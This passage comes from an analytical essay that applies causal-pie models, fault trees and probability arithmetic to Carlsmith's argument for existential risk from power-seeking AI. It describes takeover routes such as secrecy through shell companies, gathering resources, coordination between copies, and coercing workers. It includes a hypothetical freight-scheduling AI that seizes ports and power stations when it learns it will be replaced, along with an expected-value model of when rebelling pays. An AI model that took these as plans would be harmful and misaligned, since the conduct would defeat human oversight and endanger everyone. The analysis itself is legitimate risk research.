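The newest of the three Claude models in Anthropic's cases, an internal research model, looks more encouraging because it stopped its attack without prompting once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond more appropriately, but it cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Carlsmith's worry that warnings may disappear applies here, because a model that stops to avoid harming real people would look the same from outside as one that stops because real victims might report it. Nothing Anthropic published suggests the second explanation,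 but a single good decision can't rule it out.

The 2026 responses are also more informative about premise 4 than about premise 5. Premise 5 concerns futures in which misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite any smaller, earlier warnings. Such a future is less likely if developers keep reacting to small incidents as they did in 2026, and its arrival would suggest that those reactions had stopped or did not work.

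## Disempowerment and existential catastrophe

A trillion dollars of damage would fall far short of ending human control. Carlsmith compares it to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and Americans did not lose control of their country as a result. Premise 5 covers the entire step from damage on this scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and Carlsmith gave it a probability of 40%.

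### The outcome as a premise

Premise 5 fails the distinctness test because it describes the outcome the pie is supposed to explain. In Carlsmith's wording, power-seeking will "scale" until it disempowers humanity. This scaling is the growth of the systems' power from a little to nearly all of it, although the word may suggest a separate cause. Suppose AI systems take over a country's banks in March, its power grid in June and its army in September. Losing the banks may help cause the loss of the army, but it is still a stage of the country's loss of control, as the kitchen fire was a stage of the house fire.

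The 40% therefore depends on causes that have no premise of their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned systems are better at attacking than people are at defending in half of the futures that premise 5 concerns. If they take over in 70% of those futures and in 10% of the others, the probability of disempowerment is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

Somebody else might think mainly about secrecy. If they expect the systems to escape notice in half of the futures, take over in 80% of those, and always fail when people notice them, they also arrive at 40%. The two people give premise 5 the same probability but disagree about what would cause it to come true.

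Disagreement about the probability of premise 5 is just as hard to interpret. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports how superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, rated Carlsmith's premises for the forecasting company Good Judgment. By May 2023 they gave premise 5 a probability of 5%, compared with his 40%. The gap doesn't show whether they expected weaker systems, better defences or something else. Carlsmith did not find their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

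### The causes behind the 40%

Carlsmith discusses the missing causes in a passage on how AI systems would compete with people for power. A system's success depends on its capability and on the strength of the opposition. A system could outperform the best individual worker and still be unable to beat the best organisations with the best technology. By the time APS systems exist, those organisations may also have well-behaved AI systems to help them.

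Taking power is harder when people know about it and are trying to stop it, so an AI system might hide behind a shell company or impersonate a human. Some research and manufacturing is hard to hide, though, because it requires large buildings and a lot of equipment.

More computing power would let a system run more copies of itself, and money would let it rent that power. Automated factories and weapons would be easier for it to control than ones that need human workers. Where it did need workers, it would have to pay, persuade or threaten them.

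Copies of one system may coordinate better than any human group. Even systems with different objectives might cooperate against people, though they might also fight each other. Humans could be disempowered without any single system taking control, just as chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single human rules the world.

Most of these factors can be causes, but it is easy to describe them in a way that assumes the outcome:

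| Factor | Described as an earlier cause | Described as the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| capability | Systems find security flaws faster than people can fix them. | People can do nothing to stop the systems. |
| secrecy | Auditors overlook a system's shell company. | People notice too late to keep control. |
| resources | A system steals enough money to rent more computers. | Systems control nearly all money, computers and factories. |
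| coordination | Copies of a system share stolen passwords. | Systems govern together in place of people. |
| rival AI systems | The defenders' own AI systems are slower than the attackers'. | No AI system takes orders from people any more. |

Everything in the middle column could happen without a takeover, so it can help to explain one. The right-hand column mostly describes disempowerment itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues, who describe people gradually losing control until they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". If disempowerment means losing command of resources, then people being disempowered and the systems commanding nearly all resources are the same fact.

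Carlsmith's description of a dangerous situation includes both a cause of disempowerment and some disempowerment itself. He thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and such systems also drove and controlled most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. The widespread misalignment is a cause, but people who have lost control of most economic growth have already lost a good deal of their power.

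If "correction fails" means only that nobody stops the systems from taking over, it repeats premise 5. It describes a cause when it refers to something more specific that happens before the takeover, such as a company ignoring an alarm or two governments failing to agree on a shutdown.

### What "permanently" adds

Suppose AI systems take control in 2060. In one future, people are still powerless ten thousand years later, and in another they regain control in 2300. Everything before 2300 could be the same in both, including the takeover, but only the first is a case of permanent disempowerment. Permanence therefore depends on what happens after the takeover. A component cause has to come before its outcome, so permanence can't be a component cause of the disempowerment.

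On a strict reading, nobody could confirm premise 5 in 2070. An observer could see that AI systems were in charge and that people had no obvious way to remove them, but not that this would last forever.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as humanity permanently losing both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. Handing decisions to AI systems doesn't meet this definition by itself, since people may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

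Sienicki and Sienicki also sketch a sequence in which authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, people lose the realistic means of restoring it, and permanent disempowerment follows. Their definition of the outcome already includes losing those means, so the last step adds only that the loss endures. The causes are whatever takes the means away. For example, if a country stops training engineers who can run its power grid without AI, it may not be able to take back control of the grid. The shortage of engineers comes before the takeover and could exist without one, so it can be a component cause.

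People may also be unable to remove a system that is not in full control. Carlsmith imagines one with so many back-up copies that people could destroy them all only by an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet. People might then share power with the system, which would make premise 5 false for the time being. He doubts this arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

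### Becoming a widow

Carlsmith's premise 6 is that disempowerment will *constitute* an existential catastrophe. Other versions of the argument use causal language. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes AI systems that disempower humanity and then "cause an existential catastrophe", and Thorstad also writes of "causing" one when he introduces the argument.

Xanthippe became a widow the moment her husband Socrates died in an Athenian prison, wherever she was and whether or not she had heard the news. Her becoming a widow consisted in his death, just as a man's becoming an uncle consists in a birth. According to Theopolis Institute's *Cambridge Non-Events* (2008), Kim held that her widowhood depends on the death, but not causally. The philosopher Paul Helm objected in 1975 that becoming a widow isn't an event, so it can't depend on other events. On either view, the death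 did not cause a second event called widowhood.

Premise 6 connects disempowerment to catastrophe in the same way. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, understands an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have. That reduction happens as soon as the better futures are out of reach, even if the worst consequences take centuries to arrive. Losing control of the future leaves no time to intervene before the futures that depended on that control are lost, whereas somebody could put out a fire after it reaches the curtain and before it reaches the hall. Carlsmith's three-premise version combines disempowerment and catastrophe in a single claim, that the systems will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe".

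We can't remove premise 6 as we would remove a cause. Preventing the disempowerment would prevent the catastrophe, but only because the disempowerment is itself the catastrophe. If everyone adopted a narrower definition of "existential catastrophe", the premise could become false, but the takeover and everything after it would be unchanged.

Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on how we judge humanity's potential. If we judge it by the best future still open to us, a takeover might not count, because the systems could still choose to create a wonderful future, in the sense that a person beside a window could jump out of it even if she has no intention of doing so. If we judge it by the expected value of the future, discovering that the universe is much smaller than we thought might count as an existential catastrophe, even though only our knowledge would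 have changed. Carlsmith describes both problems and leaves them open.

Causal language fits if the catastrophe is human extinction. For example, AI systems could take control in 2060 and neglect the farmland, and people could die out by 2100. The takeover and the extinction would be separate events, and somebody might still save the farmland between them. But premise 6 doesn't require extinction, since humanity could lose most of its potential while people remained alive and even comfortable.

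### Would it be a catastrophe?

One objection to premise 6 is that AI systems might create a good future. Perhaps all sufficiently intelligent agents come to pursue the same objectives because those objectives are right. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason for optimism. He argues that if you build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty instead.

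He finds it harder to assess other reasons for convergence, such as the possibility that intelligent agents benefit from cooperating. However, plenty of intelligent and strategic humans have committed atrocities, and systems much more powerful than people would gain little from being nice to them. The future might also be good because the systems are conscious and enjoy their lives, or because their objectives are partly aligned with ours.

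Another objection is that a future without humans might not be bad. Thorstad mentions several philosophical positions that could support this, although his own case against the argument doesn't rely on them. Some philosophers deny that creating people with good lives makes the world better. If they are right, it may not be bad if trillions of possible future people never exist. A future without humans might also not be bad if our descendants would have suffered, or if the beings that replaced us were wiser and more numerous than we are. But disempowerment could leave billions of people alive and miserable, and the view about creating people gives no reason to think that would be acceptable.

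*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a broader challenge from Nyholm, who in 2022 questioned the assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad.

Carlsmith agrees that humans have no deep right to rule over the systems they build. AI systems may deserve moral concern and have just claims to political rights, and sharing power with them may be the right path. But he argues that people should choose that path deliberately, once they understand what is at stake, instead of having systems they no longer control force it on them.

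This is a good reason to avoid an involuntary takeover, but it doesn't quite establish premise 6, because a future can be forced on people and still be valuable. Carlsmith also needs the claim that a future chosen by systems with unintended objectives would probably be far worse than one that people had time to think about. That seems plausible, since nobody would have selected those objectives for the future they would produce. But Carlsmith gives premise 6 a probability of 95% while admitting that he hasn't thought about it very much, and the superforecasters gave it only 40%.

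### What the systems would do with power

AI systems could disempower humanity without clearly destroying its potential. Suppose two groups of AI systems disempower humanity by seizing power in exactly the same way in 2060. One group looks after people and spends the next million years filling the galaxy with happy lives. The other clearly destroys humanity's potential by covering the Earth with data centres that calculate digits of pi.

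The difference comes from the systems' values, which exist before the takeover and cause the future to be good or bad through the actions they lead to. If somebody had trained the second group to share the first group's values, people would still have lost power, but most of the value of the future might have survived. The systems' values can therefore be a component cause of the catastrophe, even though the label "catastrophe" can't.

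Premise 6 combines a causal forecast of what systems with objectives like these would do once in charge with a value judgement about how bad the resulting future would be. No fact about AI settles the value judgement. For example, someone could be certain that the systems would replace humanity with billions of contented digital minds and still not know whether to call this a catastrophe.

Carlsmith says he is less inclined to defer to the superforecasters about premise 6 because it is largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. This is a fair reply about the premise's value judgement but less convincing about its forecast, although nobody has a track record of predicting how AI systems would behave after taking over the world.

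The slice for misaligned objectives describes systems that would seek power in unintended ways, as both groups did. It doesn't specify what they would do with that power, so it doesn't cover this forecast. If the pie's outcome is permanent disempowerment, the systems' plans for afterwards matter only if they affect how the systems take or keep power. If the outcome is existential catastrophe, the pie also needs systems whose values would lead them to waste the future.

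## A rebuilt set of components and its alternatives

The six premises include most of the components a pie would need, but they don't form one pie as they stand. To build one, we first have to define the outcome, which here is that AI systems permanently disempower humanity, whether or not this would be a catastrophe. Since permanence depends partly on later events, we can take it to mean that people have no realistic way of regaining control. Rothman and Greenland date a disease from its earliest stage. We can similarly date the takeover from when AI systems begin to take this control, so the component causes have to be in place by then.

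A candidate set has five named slices and a remainder:

- *Capable system (A)*: there is an AI system that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would let it do.
- *Objectives (B)*: its objectives would lead it to accept human disempowerment as a price of power.
- *Access (C)*: it can act on the outside world.
- *Occasion (D)*: it meets a situation in which seeking power is its favoured option.
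- *Weak defences (E)*: the defences in place beforehand aren't good enough to stop it.
- *Remainder (U)*: whatever else the takeover needs.

The first slice is close to Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. He considered defining the dangerous systems by their effects, as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He rejected this because disempowering everybody would itself be such a change, so the change would be "the result, not the cause" of what he wanted to forecast.

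The objectives slice is narrower than misalignment. Thorstad's system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, but it wouldn't accept humanity's disempowerment to get more tea. The slice also leaves out the system's circumstances, which now have their own slice.

An attempt to seize power is a cause of the takeover, but it has no slice in the pie. The occasion matters only because it leads to an attempt, so a pie with both would have a redundant slice. Listing the occasion rather than the attempt shows more clearly what people could change beforehand.

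| Part of Carlsmith's argument | What it is | Place in the rebuilt set |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems | upstream cause | makes A possible |
| 2. They have strong incentives to | upstream cause | makes A and C likelier, and affects E |
| 3. Alignment is much harder than building tempting unsafe systems | upstream cause | makes B likelier, and affects E |
| 4. Deployed systems meet inputs on which they seek power | two slices | C and D |
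| 4. They do over $1 trillion of damage | evidential condition, sometimes a stage | none |
| 5. The power-seeking disempowers humanity | the outcome | none, though E is among its causes |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | mostly a definition | none |

Some well-known ideas about AI risk have no slice either. Carlsmith finds that people often assume the danger requires a dramatic "take-off" from fairly advanced AI to something much more powerful. The take-off might be very fast, break with past trends, leave one group far ahead of the rest, or involve AI systems that speed up AI research or improve themselves. He thinks AI could pose serious risks without any of this. In the rebuilt set, a fast take-off is an upstream cause, because it produces capable systems sooner and gives people less time to improve their defences.

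### Removing the slices one at a time

Suppose in 2058 an APS system schedules most of the world's freight for a large shipping company. Its training left it with the objective of moving goods as fast as possible for as long as possible, and that objective gives no weight to whether people stay in charge. The system can pay bills, sign contracts and send instructions to ports.

In March the company announces that it will switch to a slower rival system at the end of the year. The freight system predicts that goods will move more slowly for decades. It has also found a flaw in the software that runs most of the world's ports, fuel depots and power stations. Their owners removed the manual controls years ago to save money. One night in June the system uses the flaw to lock everyone out. People can't get food or fuel without its cooperation, and they never regain control.

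| Slice removed | What we change | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| capable system (A) | A weaker system with the same objective schedules the freight. | It never finds the flaw, and the company replaces it. |
| objectives (B) | The system cares a great deal about people staying in charge. | It finds the flaw but doesn't use it. |
| access (C) | The system runs in a sealed simulation, and nobody acts on its output. | It can't reach the ports. |
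| occasion (D) | The company cancels the switch. | The system has too little to gain from a risky takeover. |
| weak defences (E) | Unknown to the system, the owners have kept the manual controls. | The lockout lasts an afternoon. |
| remainder (U) | The system's attack software has a bug that it failed to notice. | Most of the ports stay open. |

To remove the capable system, we have to change only its abilities and keep its objective, or we would remove two slices at once. The same system has to satisfy all of the first four slices, unless several systems work together. The pie is not complete if one system is highly capable but obedient and another is hostile but has little ability.

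Removing the occasion may only delay the takeover, since the company could decide to switch again in 2061. The occasion is still a component cause, because Rothman and Greenland require only that the outcome would not have happened *when it did* without it. But changing the system's objectives would probably protect people for longer than cancelling the announcement would.

The scenario does not require a trillion dollars of earlier damage or continuing strong incentives. The freight system does almost no damage before June. The lockout could still have happened if demand for fast freight had collapsed in May, because the manual controls were long gone by then.

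Somebody could write a story in which almost any set of slices is necessary, so although an exercise like this can expose a redundant slice, it can't show that the story is realistic.

### How the occasion depends on the defences

Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. This is usually fine, because Carlsmith pays him, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and can rely on the law to discourage theft. If Bob were better at hacking or at avoiding detection, the same precautions might no longer stop him, and stealing might become his best option. So the effectiveness of the defences affects both whether Bob tries to steal and whether he succeeds.

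The earlier inequality for going rogue shows the same dependence in the freight scenario. Suppose the system values a successful takeover at 100, has no inhibition about it, and puts the cost of a failed attempt at 50. If p is its estimate of its chance of success, then an attempt is worth

100p − 50(1 − p)

With p at 80%, an attempt is worth 70. Before the announcement, the system values its ordinary future at 95, so it doesn't try. The announcement lowers that value to 40, so the system now prefers to try. But if it knew about working manual controls that cut its chance of success to 10%, an attempt would be worth −35, and the announcement would make no difference.

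Weak defences are thus a cause of the occasion. They still need their own slice, because the defences also affect whether the system succeeds once it has decided to try.

The two slices can also differ because the system acts on what it *believes* about the defences. If it doesn't know about the manual controls, it tries and fails. If the owners removed the controls but convincingly pretend to still have them, the system sees no occasion to try, although it would have succeeded.

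Both become harder with a more capable system, because its attempts depend more closely on the true state of the defences.

Like "correction fails", "the defences can't stop it" restates the outcome unless it refers to a specific condition that someone could check beforehand. For example, an inspector could visit the ports in May to see whether they have manual controls and whether anyone has repaired the flaw.

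Whether the defences are good enough still depends on the attacker, because each increase in the attacker's capability raises the standard that the defences have to meet. The two slices therefore describe a combination of levels of capability and defence. A very capable system could complete the pie even against strong defences, while a less capable one could do so only against weak ones.

### Objections to using the model

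Epidemiologists discover component causes by comparing groups of people. They could tell that some cancers need both smoking and alcohol because they had rates for people who did one, both or neither. Human disempowerment has never happened, and if it is permanent it can happen only once, so there are no groups to compare.

However, a pie describes how a single case comes about. VanderWeele and Robins distinguish between asking what effects a cause has and asking what might have caused a particular effect. They put Rothman's model and Mackie's INUS conditions in the second group. A historian can ask what caused the First World War even though there are no other instances of it to compare.

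Without a population to study, we have less evidence, but we can get some by studying the parts. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) compares its work to NASA's planning for how a space mission could go wrong, where planners look for failures plausible enough to be worth exploring. Engineers have no record of a mission that hasn't flown, but they can test the spacecraft's valves. Similarly, developers can change an AI system's objectives in a test and see whether its behaviour changes, and port staff can practise working without their computers.

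The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways of measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI. Her example is the stress test, which central banks use to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Even good tests of this kind would show little about how all the components would act together, whereas the figures on smoking and alcohol showed the combined effect of those two causes. The rebuilt set is therefore only a hypothesis about a mechanism.

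Another objection is that Rothman's model is deterministic. A sufficient cause makes its outcome inevitable, whereas an attack by an AI system might work nine times out of ten under what seem to be identical conditions. VanderWeele and Robins allow for this by giving each factor an equation with a random term:

outcome = f(direct causes, ε)

The function f gives the outcome for every combination of its inputs. The random term ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the outcome. Named causes count as sufficient only if they produce the outcome for *every* value of ε. If the freight system's attack fails one time in ten, the five named slices are not sufficient by themselves, so the remainder has to include the condition that ε has a value for which the attack works.

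The remainder may stand for something people could discover and change, such as how busy the network is that night. If it is pure chance, the whole set is "sufficient" only because we have counted a random outcome as part of it. We can still apply the removal test. The attack has a 90% chance of working with all the named slices in place and no chance without access to the ports, so a component can be indispensable even when the mechanism doesn't always work.

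One could also keep dividing the slices. The capable system could be three slices, one for each property of an APS system, and access could have a slice for every port. Bales considers the same problem for harms from AI, where one could divide the harm from disinformation into the harm from Monday's disinformation, the harm from Tuesday's, and so on. He answers that this is neither natural nor useful, and he admits that his own divisions are partly pragmatic.

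The number of components means very little, but each one must be a cause. We could list the oxygen in each corner of a kitchen as a separate cause of a fire, but the colour of the front door still wouldn't be one. It is useful to separate components where people could change one and leave the others alone. Developers can change a system's objectives without changing its access, and the owners of a port can restore the manual controls without changing the system at all. By this standard, planning and strategic awareness might deserve to be separate components if somebody found a way to train one without the other.

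### Other pies

Preventing this takeover wouldn't necessarily prevent others. VanderWeele and Robins call a list of sufficient sets *determinative* if the outcome occurs exactly when at least one of the sets is complete:

outcome = set 1 or set 2 or set 3 or ...

Nobody has a determinative list for the loss of human control, but there are several candidates for it.

Some of Carlsmith's exceptions don't need a new set of components. If a system escapes from a test environment or is built out of curiosity, only the causes upstream of those components change.

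A dangerous system without the APS properties needs a new set of component causes. Carlsmith mentions computer viruses and "grey goo", imaginary machines that only copy themselves, as things that spread without the kind of agency that worries him. A self-copying program could cripple the world's computers without having any objectives or plans. But it is less clear how such a program would keep people out of power permanently, since it couldn't work out new ways to resist removal.

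People could also supply the planning. Stuxnet, a computer worm from 2010, reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action at an Iranian nuclear plant (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). The people behind the worm chose its target, and it had no goals of its own. A small group could use a far more capable AI system in the same way to take power from everyone else. This pie leaves out the system's planning and strategic awareness and replaces its objectives with the group's. Making AI systems obedient would not prevent such a takeover and might help it, because the group needs a system that does what it is told.

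*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts *decisive* risks, from abrupt, large-scale events, with *accumulative* ones. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. The disruptions come from familiar problems with AI, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. The main component causes in this case are lost resilience and the shock. It doesn't require an APS system, hostile objectives or an opportunity to seize power.

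Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor. Such cases are a problem for the removal test. Suppose there are 100 equal disruptions, and any 80 of them would weaken society enough for the shock to destroy it. Each disruption belongs to a huge number of minimal sets, but removing a single disruption wouldn't save anybody. It is simpler to give the lost resilience one slice and treat the disruptions as its upstream causes. This slice has to describe a society that could still recover if the shock never came. Otherwise, it would already be part of the collapse.

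Vredenburgh uses financial crises as her model of accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that the system could no longer absorb a shock. She draws two lessons for AI. First, a limit on how capable AI can become would rule out a takeover by a very capable system, but not accumulative risk. Second, a frightening accident may not come early enough to cause a ban, because society may absorb every shock until it is close to collapse.

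In May 2010, the US stock market provided a small example of how a system can fail suddenly after a slow build-up. Chin describes how one very large sell order and the responses of high-speed trading programs wiped almost $1 trillion off share values within half an hour. Such programs had taken years to spread through the market, and none had a crash as its goal, but prices fell in minutes. Prices also rebounded within that half hour, so the example doesn't support the claim that the damage would be permanent.

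Bales's polycrisis model is similar. He assumes that no AI system is insatiable enough to conquer the world, that nobody dominates everyone else at the start, and that change is slow enough for people to follow. AI still causes many harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and each can weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Bales points out that the peaks of Covid-19 left the UK's health systems with little spare capacity, and that frequent AI disasters could overload institutions in the same way.

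Bales claims that the harms would do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. The figures on smoking and alcohol have this form too, but they count cases of one disease, whereas Bales adds up different harms. Two harms could do far more damage together than separately, yet society might still avoid a permanent catastrophe, or suffer one for other reasons. Bales notes that his model could be strengthened by requiring the interactions to affect whether the catastrophe occurs, but he keeps the weaker version. So a harm can contribute to his polycrisis without being a component cause of the catastrophe.

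One of his routes, *systemic control loss*, is closest to the rebuilt set. Companies and governments that let AI make their decisions outcompete those that don't, until AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society. The systems may pursue something easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of what people care about. People would struggle to take back control, because any group that stopped using AI would fall behind and many people would have lost the necessary skills. This pie has no slice for hostile objectives or for an occasion, because nobody seizes control.

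| Route | Slices it drops | What it needs instead | Who is in control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-copying program | planning and strategic awareness (part of A), B, D | automatic copying | nobody |
| people using a capable AI system | planning and strategic awareness (part of A), the system's own objectives (B) | people with a plan to take power | a small group of people |
| accumulative risk | A, B, D | lost resilience and a shock | possibly nobody |
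| systemic control loss | B, D | pressure to hand decisions to AI | AI systems |

Only systemic control loss ends with AI systems in control, so it is the only alternative pie for the outcome chosen here. The others are pies for a wider outcome, an existential catastrophe that involves AI, so they don't contradict the rebuilt set.

### Fault trees

Chin describes each catastrophe as a path from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI system, the event is the system creating biological weapons and building drones, and the consequence is human extinction. This summary shows the order of the steps but not the conditions that allow each one. For example, the system must have a goal that conflicts with human survival, and people must be unable to stop the drones.

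Engineers include such conditions in a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with the failure they want to explain and works backwards through its causes. Under an AND gate, all of the listed events must happen, and under an OR gate, one is enough. The engineers stop at basic events, which they don't need to break down further. A *minimal cut set* is a group of basic events that together produce the failure, but wouldn't if any one of them were removed. In 2017 the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees to show how combinations of events could lead to a catastrophe from superintelligent AI.

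In the freight scenario, suppose the system could also have taken over the ports by sending forged orders to staff who had no way of checking them. The tree would then be

takeover = A and B and C and D and (defences fail)

defences fail = (unrepaired flaw and no manual controls) or (staff can't check orders)

It has two minimal cut sets:

1. A, B, C, D, an unrepaired flaw and no manual controls
2. A, B, C, D and staff who can't check orders

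Each cut set is a causal pie without the slice for the remaining causes. Repairing the flaw blocks only the first cut set, and the system could still use forged orders. The pie showed weak defences as a single slice, which hid this second route, so a fault tree is more useful for deciding what to repair.

A fault tree can also show intermediate stages, such as "defences fail", above the basic events that lead to them. Carlsmith's list of premises has no such levels, which makes it easier to mistake disempowerment for another component cause.

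The disadvantage of a fault tree is that it normally has no component for unknown causes. Its basic events are supposed to be sufficient to produce the outcome, which is reasonable to claim for a pump but much harder to defend for a civilisation. The simplest calculations also treat the basic events as independent, and the occasion for a takeover clearly depends on the defences.

### Whether any component is necessary

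The first four slices appear in both cut sets of the freight tree only because the tree covers one kind of takeover. A necessary cause must appear in every pie, including those nobody has thought of. VanderWeele and Robins show that even a complete list of the minimal sufficient sets formed from a given collection of events may not cover every way the outcome can occur.

AI systems could disempower humanity through systemic control loss, which requires neither hostile objectives nor an occasion. It may not require an APS system either, if people hand their decisions to thousands of narrow programs.

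Access is a better candidate for a necessary component, since AI systems can't take control of a world they have no influence over. But this follows from what "taking control" means. The existence of AI systems is necessary for a similar reason, since the outcome is defined as a takeover by AI systems. If "weak defences" covers any failure to prevent the takeover, then weak defences are necessary, but the phrase is almost uninformative. If it means something specific, such as a lack of manual controls, a takeover could probably happen without it.

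Yellow corn, by contrast, is not part of what "yellow shanks" means. People had to discover that the birds must eat it to develop the trait, and nobody has made a comparable discovery about the loss of human control.

Carlsmith words premises 4 and 5 as claims about power-seeking by APS systems with faulty objectives, which can make such a system seem necessary. It is necessary by definition for the catastrophe he set out to estimate. But if the aim is to prevent any permanent loss of human control, aligning every APS system would rule out only the losses that depend on misaligned ones.

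## What the premises' probabilities say about causes

In 2021 Carlsmith gave strong incentives a probability of 80% and alignment difficulty 40%. These numbers are only his confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true. A reader therefore can't conclude that incentives are the more important cause because they are more likely to be present, or that alignment difficulty is more important because it lowers the overall probability more.

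| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. feasibility | 65% | 65% |
| 2. incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. high-impact power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These figures are only illustrative here. When he chose them, Carlsmith asked readers to hold them very lightly, and his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The figures for premises 1 and 2 are also out of date. If someone now treats both premises as certain and keeps the other four figures, the overall probability is 9.9%.

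### How the premises narrow the outcome

Premises 1 and 4 follow from premise 5, so among the first five premises, only 2 and 3 add conditions to that outcome. The 5.4% in the table is therefore the joint probability that misaligned power-seeking disempowers humanity, that the incentives were strong, and that alignment was much harder than building tempting unsafe systems. Dropping the conditions about incentives and alignment can only raise the probability, so his final figure is a lower bound.

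How far the total probability of catastrophe could rise depends on how many catastrophes would happen without strong incentives or hard alignment. Carlsmith discussed this with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who published their exchange as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). The main cases Carlsmith raised were futures in which the incentives are too weak to satisfy premise 2, and futures in which alignment is easy but people fail at it anyway. He didn't think these came close to making up half of the risk. If they did, the total would be about 10%. He would add one or two percentage points, which brings the total to between 6% and 7%.

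His version with three premises gives another way to check the total. The premises are that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build APS systems at a feasible cost (65%).
2. Alignment will be much harder than building tempting unsafe systems (35%).
3. Deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe (20%).

These multiply to about 4.6%, slightly less than the 5.1% from six premises. But the three premises together must be at least as probable as the six, because all three are true in any future where all six are.

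We can find the discrepancy by working out what the two sets of numbers imply about each other. Carlsmith lowered alignment difficulty from 40% to 35% because the shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives. If x is the probability of alignment difficulty without strong incentives, then

35% = 80% × 40% + 20% × x

so x is 15%. It also follows that in 32 of every 35 futures with hard alignment, or about 91%, the incentives are strong. In those futures, the longer version gives a 65% × 40% × 95% = 24.7% chance of catastrophe. The last premise of the shorter version should therefore have a probability of at least

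91% × 24.7% ≈ 22.6%

even if catastrophe never happens without strong incentives. Carlsmith wrote 20%. All of his numbers are multiples of five, so rounding is enough to explain the gap, and he described both totals as about 5%.

### Shares of the logarithm

One might try to measure the importance of each premise by how much it contributes to the final figure. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so each premise can have a share of the total:

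share of a premise = log(its probability) / log(product of all six)

| Premise | Share |
|---|---|
| 1. feasibility | 14.5% |
| 2. incentives | 7.5% |
| 3. alignment difficulty | 31% |
| 4. high-impact power-seeking | 14.5% |
| 5. disempowerment | 31% |
| 6. catastrophe | 2% |

This table doesn't show that alignment difficulty is about four times as powerful a cause as incentives. Disempowerment has the same share as alignment difficulty, although it is the outcome, not a cause.

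The shares can also change without any change in the causes. If premises 1 and 2 became certain, their shares would fall to zero and the share of alignment difficulty would rise from 31% to 40%, even though alignment would be no harder and a misaligned system no more dangerous. Oxygen likewise has a share of zero in an insurer's calculation, because every house has it.

The order of the premises affects their shares but not the final probability. If Carlsmith had started with premise 5 and then asked about the others, premises 1 and 4 would have had no share, because they are certain given premise 5.

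The shares measure how much of his doubt about the conclusion Carlsmith placed on each premise when he went through them in that order. This might help someone decide which question to investigate next, but a person can be very uncertain about something that makes little difference to the outcome, or completely certain about something the outcome requires.

### Observing a failure and causing one

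Premise 5 has a probability of 40% given premise 4, so someone who learns of a trillion-dollar failure should put the chance of disempowerment at 40%. Causing such a failure wouldn't necessarily produce a 40% chance of disempowerment.

Carlsmith's reasons for doubting premise 4 help explain the difference. He expected plenty of warning shots before any failure that large, so the premise requires people to have responded to them inadequately. He also expected companies and governments to have strong reasons to avoid a mistake costing trillions. A failure on this scale would therefore be a sign of weak institutions, which would also be bad at containing it.

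Suppose, with invented numbers, that premises 1 to 3 are true and institutions are equally likely to be weak or strong:

| Institutions | Chance of a large failure | Chance of disempowerment after one |
|---|---|---|
| weak | 90% | 50% |
| strong | 40% | 17.5% |

The average chance of a large failure is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's probability for premise 4. Among the futures in which one happens, institutions are weak in 45 out of every 65, or about 69%. The chance of disempowerment after we observe a large failure is

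P(disempowerment | failure) = 69% × 50% + 31% × 17.5% ≈ 40%

which is his probability for premise 5.

Now suppose that somebody makes a large failure happen from outside, whatever the institutions are like. A saboteur might give a misaligned system the passwords to several power grids, for example. The failure no longer reveals anything about the institutions, so they are still equally likely to be weak or strong:

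P(disempowerment | do(failure)) = 50% × 50% + 50% × 17.5% = 33.75%

The difference of about six percentage points comes entirely from what the failure indicates about institutions, and not from anything the damage does.

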